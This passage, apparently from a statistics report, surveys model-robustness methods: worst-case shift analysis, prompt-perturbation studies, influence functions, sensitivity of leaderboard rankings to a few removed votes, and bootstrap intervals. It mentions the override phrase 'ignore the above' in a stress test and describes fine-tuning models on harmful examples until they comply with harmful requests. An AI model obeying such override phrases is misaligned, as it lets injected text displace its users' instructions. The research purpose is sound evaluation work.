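The output is the altered and reweighted dataset and the total cost, where a higher cost means a more stable model. If θ₁ is infinite, only reweighting remains, as with the s-value. For neural networks, step 1 is itself a difficult search. If the algorithm misses the most damaging alteration, it overstates the cost, and the model looks more stable than it is.

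Blanchet and colleagues tested small neural networks that predicted from 76 features whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year. They used data from 2,000 people for training and another 2,000 for the analysis. One network was trained normally, one was trained on altered inputs (adversarial training), and one was trained with extra weight on the examples with the highest losses. The limit was an average loss of 3, a drastic failure that corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of only 5%. Both special methods made the network clearly more stable than ordinary training did. The adversarially trained network held up better when the analysis put a low penalty on altering inputs, and the network trained with extra weight on high-loss examples held up better when the penalty on reweighting was low, so robustness to one kind of shift did not guarantee robustness to the other.

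They then let the search alter only one feature at a time, with an error rate of 40% as the limit. The ordinary network was most sensitive to the feature that marks a person as American Indian. Its accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group it served worst. Adversarial training that altered only the American Indian feature improved accuracy for the worst-served group more than training that altered all the racial features.

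### Whether the worst case is realistic

Worst-case searches often produce shifts that nobody expects in deployment, such as a change in people's recorded race while everything else about them stays the same. This happens because the algorithm searches for harmful shifts without information about which shifts are likely. The general s-value in the A/B example has the same problem. Its harmful shift of 0.027 nats comes from increasing the share of exactly those images that the model gets wrong, which no new scanner would do.

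The distance is also partly arbitrary. In the method of Blanchet and colleagues, recording age in months instead of years would multiply the squared distance by 144, unless the analyst rescales the features first. The analyst also chooses the ratio of θ₁ to θ₂, and that choice can change which of two models looks more stable.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, respond to the first problem by restricting what can shift. The analyst divides the variables into fixed ones (Z), ones that may shift (W) and the rest (V). The joint distribution is then

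P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z),

and only the middle factor may change. To study a change in how doctors order a blood test, for example, the analyst lets test orders shift and holds the patients' demographics and disease status fixed.

They also replace the divergence with a proportion of cases, which is easier to picture. The analyst chooses a proportion, say 40%, and the method finds the 40% of cases with the worst average loss while keeping the fixed variables at their original distribution. In the A/B example, with only the group allowed to shift, the worst 40% of inputs consist of all the B inputs (20% of the total) and an equal number of A inputs. Accuracy on them is 75%. A hospital manager would probably find "the model is still right on 75% of the worst 40% of cases" more meaningful than a divergence of 0.22 nats.

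Subbaswamy and colleagues checked the method against a real shift. They took a sepsis model developed at a hospital where doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of emergency patients. Using 10,000 held-out patients, they estimated how accurate the model would be if ordering patterns changed. The worst 39% of cases had an ordering rate of 23%, the same as at a second hospital with similar patients. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was about equal to the estimate and well within its 95% confidence interval.

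The close match is encouraging, but it is a single comparison within one health network, and it is partly luck because a worst-case estimate is meant to be a lower limit on accuracy. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time. A hospital could still use the analysis, which found that the model did worse where doctors tested widely instead of selectively, but that even doubling the ordering rate caused only a small loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such findings to write warning labels.

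Restricting the variables doesn't settle how large a shift to prepare for, but a hospital can get some guidance from its own past. If B's monthly share has ranged between 15% and 28%, the largest of those shifts from the 80/20 mix is about 0.02 nats, and the harmful shift of 0.22 is some twelve times larger. This is reassuring only while conditions stay similar, since a change such as a new scanner could cause a larger shift than any in the past. No version of the method can estimate performance in conditions missing from the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department records can't reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care.

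### Rewording prompts

Worst-case analysis is harder to apply to language models because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. The slides *An Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts Enhances Trustworthy AI* (Liu, 2025) adapt the method of Blanchet and colleagues by basing the distance between prompts on similarity of meaning and on length. The stability ranking of eight open models, all now old, changed with the kind of shift and the error limit. Mistral 7B was among the most stable at answering harmless questions but much less stable at refusing harmful ones.

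Most researchers use perturbation tests instead. They keep the task and the correct answer the same, vary something that shouldn't matter, and count how many answers change. The best-known results date from 2024. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) describes a study from that year in which changing only the prompt format moved accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points. Another 2024 study, GSM-Symbolic, rewrote 100 grade-school maths problems with new names and numbers. Models were less accurate on the new versions, and adding one clause that only looked relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%. The paper concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

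Part of that evidence has since weakened. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the original 25 models. It used 50 variants of each problem and accounted for the fact that variants of the same problem are not independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. After adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. With only 100 underlying problems, a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is stable, and the paper did not retest the irrelevant clauses.

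Golsefid's own experiment used the same 100 problems but applied each kind of change at up to five levels of severity, for 4,473 tests in all. For each kind, the "collapse point" is the lowest severity at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's usual accuracy, so it roughly corresponds to the smallest harmful shift. The stronger of the four models, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and changes of format. All four collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. This may not always be a fault, since a user who adds "ignore the above" may mean it. All four also did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

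The largest recent comparison is by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, who applied harmless changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, they took the version that hurt a model most and averaged the loss over the benchmarks. These are some of the losses, in points of accuracy:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
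| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models are far less sensitive to stray characters than the small Llama model, but they lose almost as much from typos. The figures probably overstate the typical loss, because each comes from the worst of several variants. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning. Both commercial models are now well behind the leading ones, and none of these experiments covers the models released in late 2026. Comparing the largest loss in the table, 21.6 points, with the 76-point swing of 2024 doesn't measure the rate of improvement, because the table gives averages over six benchmarks and the swing was an extreme case on one task.

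A loss of a few points can still affect a decision, since a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance between wordings of the same question. Two models could each be right 84% of the time, one by always getting the same questions right however they are worded, and the other by getting every question right in 84% of its wordings. An ordinary benchmark can't distinguish them, but wording accounts for none of the variance in the first model and all of it in the second. In the experiment, wording accounted for up to half of a model's variance. This is an upper limit, because each prompt ran only once and some of the variation may be due to chance.

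Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. If rewording turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the answers have changed. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore counts the changes in each direction separately.

For a safety classifier, whether the errors are false alarms or missed harmful texts may matter more than how many there are. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked small language models to choose between two lettered options, one for flagging a text as harmful and one for letting it through. Swapping the letters cut the false alarm rate of Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark from 97% to 33%, while the share of harmful texts it missed rose only from 0% to 3%. On another benchmark, Gemma 2 9B flagged too many texts before the swap, which raised the share of harmful texts it missed from 6% to 46%. A developer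 who tested only one order would have misjudged the errors to expect from either model.

### Changing the subject matter

Like wording, the kind of item being counted shouldn't affect a model's accuracy. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (January 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka tested whether it does. They gave four models lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols such as emojis, and asked how many items each list had. The lists had from 7 to about 650 unique items, separated by vertical bars. The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on its best and worst categories.

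The gap between the best and worst of the six categories was about 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The paper's headline figure of over 40% therefore applies only to o3. The results imply that each category had about 80 lists. With that many, a model that was right half the time in every category would still show an average gap of about 14 points by chance. The gaps for o3 and Claude are too large to be explained this way, but those for DeepSeek and Kimi may be noise.

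Ríos-García and colleagues told o3 which separator the list used, and the gap was still 40 points. When they put tags around every item, o3's gap was 41 points, though DeepSeek's fell to 2.5. So o3's gap probably didn't come from trouble telling where one item ended and the next began. Another control gave the lists equal numbers of tokens, and the gaps remained above 25 points for all four models. But a chemical name takes about 41 tokens and a symbol about 3, so a list of 10,000 tokens holds roughly 240 chemicals or 3,500 symbols. This control therefore replaces a difference in token count with a larger difference in the number of items.

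They conclude that the meaning of the items causes the gap, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. When they shuffled the tokens within each item, which destroys most of the meaning, and told the models what the separator was, the results hardly changed. The models may be reacting to typical sequences of tokens in each category rather than to the items' meaning.

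Either way, a developer who tests a counting step on cities can't assume that it will work on chemicals. Giving the models a Python tool, which makes counting trivial, raised accuracy but also widened the gap. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may count better.

### Damage to the model itself

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (Wang and Bagci, November 2026) reports that a model's abilities break down in nearly the same order whatever the disturbance. If this held for changes in the inputs, one stress test could predict the results of many others.

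All seven disturbances in the study change the model's weights or structure, not its inputs. Four are random: adding noise to the weights, setting some of them to zero, switching off neurons and removing layers. The other three are standard ways to make a model smaller. Wanda and SparseGPT delete weights that seem unimportant, and GPTQ stores the weights with less precision.

Wang and Bagci applied random disturbances and compression to eight open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured their performance on 16 tasks. Within a model, tasks failed in a similar order, with a median correlation of 0.90 between different random disturbances and 0.875 between random disturbances and compression. Tasks failed earlier if the intact model favored the right answer by only a small margin. Recall of rare facts failed before recall of common ones, and tasks whose answers had to fit a template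 failed before multiple-choice tasks.

The order also has limits that the title doesn't mention. It held only for short answers. On longer tasks, such as writing code or reasoning step by step, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place, fewer than Wang and Bagci had predicted. Under GPTQ, the order in one model barely predicted the order in another, with a median correlation of 0.095. A hospital that wants to shrink a model to run on its own computers could use these results to decide which abilities to check first, starting with the model's knowledge of rare diagnoses. The results can't be used to predict what happens when patients or doctors phrase their questions differently.

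## Influence functions: which training examples a result depends on

An influence function estimates how a model, and its loss on a chosen input, would differ if one training example had counted slightly more or less in training. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it and retrain the model, but doing this for every example in a training set of a million would require a million training runs. Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s as a shortcut. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to machine learning and used it to debug models and find errors in datasets.

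### Deriving the formula

Training chooses the parameters θ, the model's adjustable numbers, that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Suppose one example z gets a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(average loss over the training set) + ε × (loss on z).

At the minimum, the slope of this sum is zero in every direction. The extra term adds a slope of εg, where the gradient g is the slope of the loss on z with respect to each parameter. The parameters have to move until the slope of the average loss cancels it. How far they move depends on the Hessian matrix H, which describes the curvature of the average loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change. For small ε, the two slopes cancel when H × (change in θ) + εg = 0, so

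change in θ = −ε H⁻¹ g.

The loss on a chosen input, called the query, then changes by the query's own gradient q times the change in θ. Deleting z removes its weight of 1/n, so ε is −1/n. The predicted change in the query's loss is therefore

(1/n) qᵀ H⁻¹ g.

The vector g gives the direction in which z pulled the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions that few other examples constrain. The query gradient q determines whether the change helps or hurts on the query. If the result is positive, deleting z would raise the query loss, so z was helpful. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score similarly means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the example. Some other papers use the opposite sign.

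A sample mean is a good test case because the exact answer is easy to calculate. Suppose ten values have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14. The mean is the θ that minimises the average of ½(x − θ)². For the value 14, the gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that deleting this value changes the mean by −9/10 = −0.9. The other nine values add up to 36, so their mean is 4 and the true change is −1. For a mean, the formula always gives (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 1,000 values it is off by 0.1%.

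For the A/B example, imagine a very simple model that estimates one number per group, the probability that an image shows disease. It learned from 800 A images and 200 B images. Of the B images, 80 had the label "diseased", so its estimate for B is 40%. The query is a new B image from a patient who has the disease, and the loss is again half the squared error. The curvature is 0.8 for the A parameter and 0.2 for the B parameter, in proportion to the number of images. The inverses are 1.25 and 5, so with equal gradients a B image moves its parameter four times as far as an A image does. For this query,

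- deleting an A image changes nothing
- deleting a B image labelled "diseased" raises the loss by (1/1,000) × 0.6 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.0018
- deleting a B image labelled "healthy" lowers the loss by (1/1,000) × 0.6 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.0012.

Refitting the model without one of the healthy images lowers the loss by 0.001204, so the formula is almost exact here.

### Tracing failures back to the training data

After a shift, developers can collect deployment inputs that the model got wrong, find their correct labels and use the whole set as the query. Zhang and Amiri (2025) write the formula this way in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, with q as the average gradient over a set of inputs. Developers then score every training example. The most harmful examples are worth checking for errors or outdated labels, and the most helpful ones indicate what kind of data to collect more of.

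A training example can be harmful without being faulty. In the A/B calculation, every healthy B image is harmful to the query, even if all the labels are right. Deleting these images would improve the prediction for this patient but worsen predictions for healthy patients. Scoring examples against correct predictions as well as failures is therefore safer than deleting them based on failures alone. The formula also doesn't work for a group that is missing from training. With no B images, the curvature for the B parameter would be zero and H would have no inverse.

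Finding wrong labels is one of the better-established uses of influence functions. Zhang and Amiri flipped 20% of the labels in sets of sentences, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on them and used influence scores to look for the flipped examples. On four datasets, their method had detection scores between 0.79 and 0.94 (1 is perfect) in one setting. LiSSA, an older way to approximate H⁻¹, scored between 0.50 and 0.67 in the same setting, so detection depends heavily on the quality of the approximation.

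### Why the formula strains in neural networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that modern networks have many optima and that training usually stops before reaching one. H may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, but this changes the scores. Without damping, a B image in the A/B example moves its parameter four times as far as an A image moves its own. The ratio falls to 3 with λ = 0.1 and to 1.06 with λ = 10.

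The Hessian is also far too large to store, let alone invert. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, so the Hessian of a network with 100 million parameters has 10¹⁶ entries.

Even retraining doesn't give a clear answer to check the formula against. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 described earlier differed only in their random seed, yet their accuracy on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The effect of deleting one photograph from more than a million would be very hard to detect against that variation.

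Adding up individual scores can also be misleading for groups. If someone deletes all 120 healthy B images, the formula predicts that the model's estimate for B will rise by 0.2 points per image, from 40% to 64%. But only diseased images remain, so the estimate becomes 100%. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds the next term of the expansion, which improved the match with true effects in linear models. In this example, a second-order term would bring the prediction to 78%, which is closer but still far off.

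### What the scores approximate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured why the scores differ from the results of retraining. They found five sources of difference:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the finished model.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their old values.
- Extra training changes an unfinished model even if nobody deletes anything.
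- The formula assumes that effects grow in a straight line with the weight.
- Software only approximates H⁻¹.

Most of the gap came from the restart, the damping and the unfinished training. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which these three things don't affect. It is the set of parameters that minimises

(average change in predictions on the training set) − (1/n) × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (squared change in parameters).

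When the loss is half the squared error, the change in a prediction is measured as half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The PBRF makes the finished model do worse on z while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation between the predicted change in test loss and the change by each of three measures:

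| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training of the finished model | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The negative values for retraining are probably noise, since there were only 20 deletions, but there is no sign that the scores predict the effect of retraining. For logistic regression, a simpler model whose loss has a single minimum, the scores matched retraining well.

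Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding wrong labels, and that part of what retraining measures is a nuisance. This seems right for understanding an existing model, but a developer who plans to delete data and retrain needs to know what the retrained model will do, and a high correlation with the PBRF doesn't establish that. The PBRF also doesn't remove the problem with groups, since Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they deleted more examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore compares its estimates for groups with the full PBRF rather than a straight-line version.

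### Approximating the curvature

Three common methods differ mainly in what they use in place of H.

Gradient similarity compares q with g directly, without accounting for curvature. An example gets a high score if it pulls the parameters in the same direction as the query. In the A/B example, this method would count a pull from an A image the same as one from a B image, although the B image moves its parameter four times as far.

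TrackStar measures how much the gradients vary in each direction, across both the training examples and the queries, and uses this as a rough measure of curvature. This gives less weight to directions that many gradients share. For instance, if every query has the form "X is the capital of Y", the effect of the shared wording shouldn't outweigh the effect of the particular city.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closer to the real Hessian. It treats each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs. K-FAC assumes these two are independent, so it can describe the layer's curvature with one matrix for the inputs and another for the error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 1 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 2 million in total.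 A variant, EK-FAC, corrects some of the error from the independence assumption with another pass over the data.

Storing one gradient per training example also takes a lot of space, because each gradient is as large as the model. Many methods therefore compress the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar they are.

### Early work on language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to calculate scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with at most 300 million in earlier work. They found their estimates competitive with those of much slower methods. However, they compared the scores with the PBRF, not with retrained models, so the study showed that the calculation was feasible at this scale but not that the scores identify the data behind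 a model's behaviour.

Researchers have since tested this in two main ways. First, they retrain the model many times on random parts of the data. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each fine-tuned on a random half of the training text. The researchers add up the scores of the examples each version was trained on, then check whether these totals predict how the versions rank by actual loss on the query. Second, they check whether the top-ranked examples include ones that should matter, such as sentences that state the fact in question.

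Results from the second kind of test conflict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, an ordinary keyword search, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. On interventions, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting examples in large language models.

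Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported some of the most negative results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion parameters, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. The fine-tuned models then answered about 90% of new harmful requests. The researchers used these answers as queries and checked whether the top-ranked training example was harmful. They compared influence methods with representation similarity, which simply looks for training examples that produce similar internal activations:

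| Test | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful examples, half of the data (Llama 2) | 93–95% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data (Llama 2) | 0.1–7% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data (Mistral) | 10–21% | 96% |
| Same emotion as the query (Llama 2) | 27–33% | 89% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem (Llama 2) | 98–99% | 100% |

The result for rare harmful data is a serious problem, because people searching for the cause of a failure are usually looking for a small part of the data. But representation similarity also looks better here than it would in practice. When Li and colleagues looked at more than the top-ranked example on Mistral with 8% harmful data, only 16% of the examples that representation similarity ranked highest were harmful. The tests also favour similarity because they count an example as influential if it belongs to the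 same category as the query. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning models on the examples each method selected. Representation similarity's examples gave better models for emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic.

Their explanations for the failure are less convincing than the results. They argue that damping makes H⁻¹ nearly the same in every direction, so the curvature adds nothing. By their own error formula, this holds only if the damping is much larger than the largest curvature. They also found that fine-tuning on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless data, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. They conclude that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. However, influence scores for a query depend on the direction the parameters move as well as how far.

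### Removing the influential data and retraining

Two studies from late 2026 provide better evidence because they removed training data and retrained models from scratch. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself". Dai and colleagues trained five small models, with 67 million parameters each, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence. They set aside those that contained the phenomenon and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained each model with the same starting values and data order, which removes much of the random variation between training runs.

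The experiment trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search reduced accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon reduced accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but only 0.3 on the others.

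This is good evidence that influence scores can find groups of examples that matter, even if they can't predict the effect of deleting a single one. It doesn't show that the scores predict how large a group's effect will be. The largest losses also tended to occur where the original models were weak. On one kind of question, for example, they were right only 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dai and colleagues say that in such cases, removing the examples may only have changed how the models respond to the test's sentence templates.

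Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence scores find data that carry a known property. Their method had three steps:

1. Split the training text into sentences with the property and sentences without it.
2. Train one model on everything and another without the property, and keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong.
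3. Rank the training sentences for each of these queries and count how many of the top ten have the property.

They ranked each sentence by how much more it influenced the correct version of the query than the incorrect one. The models were of the GPT-2 type, and they learned from up to 5.6 billion tokens. These are the results for the largest amounts of data:

| Property | Share of top ten with the property (best influence method) | Best method | Keyword search |
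| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There are few cars" (not "there are all cars") | up to 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% | K-FAC | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, from a mixed public corpus | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
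| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods, so the correction for curvature helps. Keyword search's perfect score on "himself" and "herself" isn't surprising, because the two versions of the query differ only in that word. The same set-up puts keyword search at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search favours any sentence that mentions France. Keyword search did substantially better when the ranking used only the correct sentence.

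The figures for facts are also less certain than those for grammar. Removing the sentences that mention a fact's two entities together, and many that mention only one of them, reduced accuracy by less than 4 points, so only 52 facts from the mixed corpus and 261 from Wikipedia qualified for the test. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France. Some were very short fragments, such as a place and a date, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to how they rescaled the gradients.

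Even when the share in the table is low, the other sentences can be relevant. For the grammatical properties, most of them contained something related, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For the five phenomena with enough sentences to compare, Dai and colleagues found that removing 60,000 influential sentences without the phenomenon did more damage than removing 60,000 random sentences with it. Searching only for sentences that contain the phenomenon can therefore miss much of what a model learned from.

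Both studies used small models, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each of theirs with only one random seed. Dai and colleagues' retraining experiments took about 5,700 GPU-hours, and repeating them with a leading language model would be impractical. But for a clinic with a small model, it seems reasonable to find candidate training examples by keyword search, similarity and influence scores, then retrain without each group of candidates to see which groups affect the result. All these methods require access to the training data.

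### Dropping a few data points to reverse a conclusion

Influence functions work for any result calculated by fitting a model to data, including an average, a treatment effect or a ranking. The formula's assumptions often hold in these simpler analyses. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) uses influence functions to find the smallest set of data points whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion.

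Trying every possible set is usually impossible. With 400 data points, there are over a billion ways to remove four, which would take 33 years at one second per analysis. Their method needs only a few steps:

1. Calculate the influence of each data point on the result.
2. Sort the data points by influence.
3. Add up the scores, starting with the most damaging, until the predicted change reverses the conclusion.
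4. Remove those points and run the analysis again.

Suppose option X beats option Y by 505 votes to 495, which puts X 0.5 percentage points above a tie. Removing one vote for X lowers its share by about 0.0495 points. Since 0.5/0.0495 is 10.1, the method predicts that removing 11 votes for X will reverse the result. It does, leaving X with 494 votes and Y with 495. If repeating an analysis without the selected data reverses its conclusion, then a set of that size can certainly reverse it, because the finding no longer depends on the approximation. If the conclusion doesn't reverse, some other set of the same size might still reverse it.

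A larger sample doesn't necessarily make a result less sensitive to removing a small share of the data. With 505,000 votes to 495,000, X's share is ten standard errors above a tie, so an ordinary test clearly shows that X is more popular in that population. But removing 10,001 of X's votes, or 1% of the total, reverses the result. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, while the share of votes that must be removed stays about the same. Broderick and colleagues show that this share depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between data points. A result can be sensitive even if the model is correct and the data contain no extreme outliers.

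Published economic studies differed widely in how much their results depended on a small part of the sample. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. In a study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, removing less than 1% of the sample reversed the sign of some estimated effects on health. Some other results held up even after the removal of 5% or 10% of the sample.

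The same check can be useful when monitoring a model. Suppose the clinic labels 200 deployment images, finds the model is right on 144 (72%), and concludes that accuracy has fallen below its 75% limit. Accuracy would return to 75% if eight of the wrong answers were removed, or if doctors had wrongly marked six right answers as errors and those labels were corrected. It would be sensible for a second doctor to check the 56 apparent errors before the clinic withdraws the model.

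### How fragile are rankings of language models?

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores θ with the Bradley-Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method of Broderick and colleagues to past votes from this site and several similar ones. The table gives the number of votes whose removal they found to be enough to change first place:

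| Ranking | Judges | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
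| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved the second-place version of GPT-4 ahead of another version. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because a vote's effect on the scores grows with the difference between the actual result and the predicted probability. That difference is 0.9 when a model with a 90% chance of winning loses, compared with 0.5 when a model loses to an equal opponent. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

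Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. That may be part of the reason, but its top two models may also have been further apart in score, and they found that sensitivity depends on this gap. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 games changed first place in a ranking of basketball teams. Basketball results don't depend on careless voters, so a sensitive ranking isn't necessarily a sign of poor data.

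One objection is that worst-case removal is unlikely in practice. If Chatbot Arena lost two votes at random, the chance of losing exactly those two would be about 1 in 1.7 billion. In the example with 505 votes to 495, losing 11 votes at random would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reversing the result. A website is also unlikely to delete exactly the votes that keep a model in first place.

Broderick and colleagues reply that data rarely go missing at random, and that the people a policy affects always differ somewhat from the people in the study. They recommend more caution about applying sensitive results to other populations, but don't recommend discarding those results. Huang and colleagues don't assume that anyone is manipulating the votes, but they cite a study in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million were enough to change the top rankings.

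The objection is right that the number of removed votes doesn't measure how likely a ranking is to change. For the two versions of GPT-4, the result mostly means they were practically tied, which a confidence interval for the difference between their scores should also show. But Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on bootstrap confidence intervals, which allow for random variation in the votes, could also change after a few removals. The check is most useful when an effect is statistically clear but small, as with the million votes, because a modest change in who votes could reverse it. It also identifies the votes responsible, so someone can check whether they look like mistakes.

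## Bootstrap tests of whether a reported result is stable

Worst-case removal finds the few data points that could reverse a result. The bootstrap measures how much a result varies when chance alone decides which data points it rests on. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it:

1. From the n cases available, draw n at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases then appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
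2. Calculate the result again on the redrawn sample.
3. Repeat this many times, for instance 10,000.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Analysts use the bootstrap for two purposes. Resampling the test set, with the model unchanged, gives an interval for a reported score. Resampling the training set and refitting the model each time shows how much the prediction for one patient would change if the developers had collected different cases. A model can pass one of these checks and fail the other, and the Royal Statistical Society's term "bootstrapped stability testing" could refer to either.

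### An interval for a reported score

Suppose the vendor in the A/B example tested the model on 500 images from the original mix, and the model got 420 of them right, or 84%. The bootstrap interval runs from about 81% to 87%. For a simple average, a formula gives the same answer without redrawing. The standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 500), or 1.6 points, and the margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.2 points.

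The model's accuracy in deployment was 72%, far outside the interval, although the interval was calculated correctly. The bootstrap redraws from the old distribution, so its interval covers only the uncertainty from testing 500 images instead of all of P. About 100 of the 500 images come from group B. In 95% of the redrawn samples, B's share lies between 16.5% and 23.5%, and a sample with 60% B practically never occurs. Testing more images from the same source would narrow the interval and make the problem look smaller than it is. With 50,000 images, the interval would run from 83.7% to 84.3%.

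### Resampling whole sites

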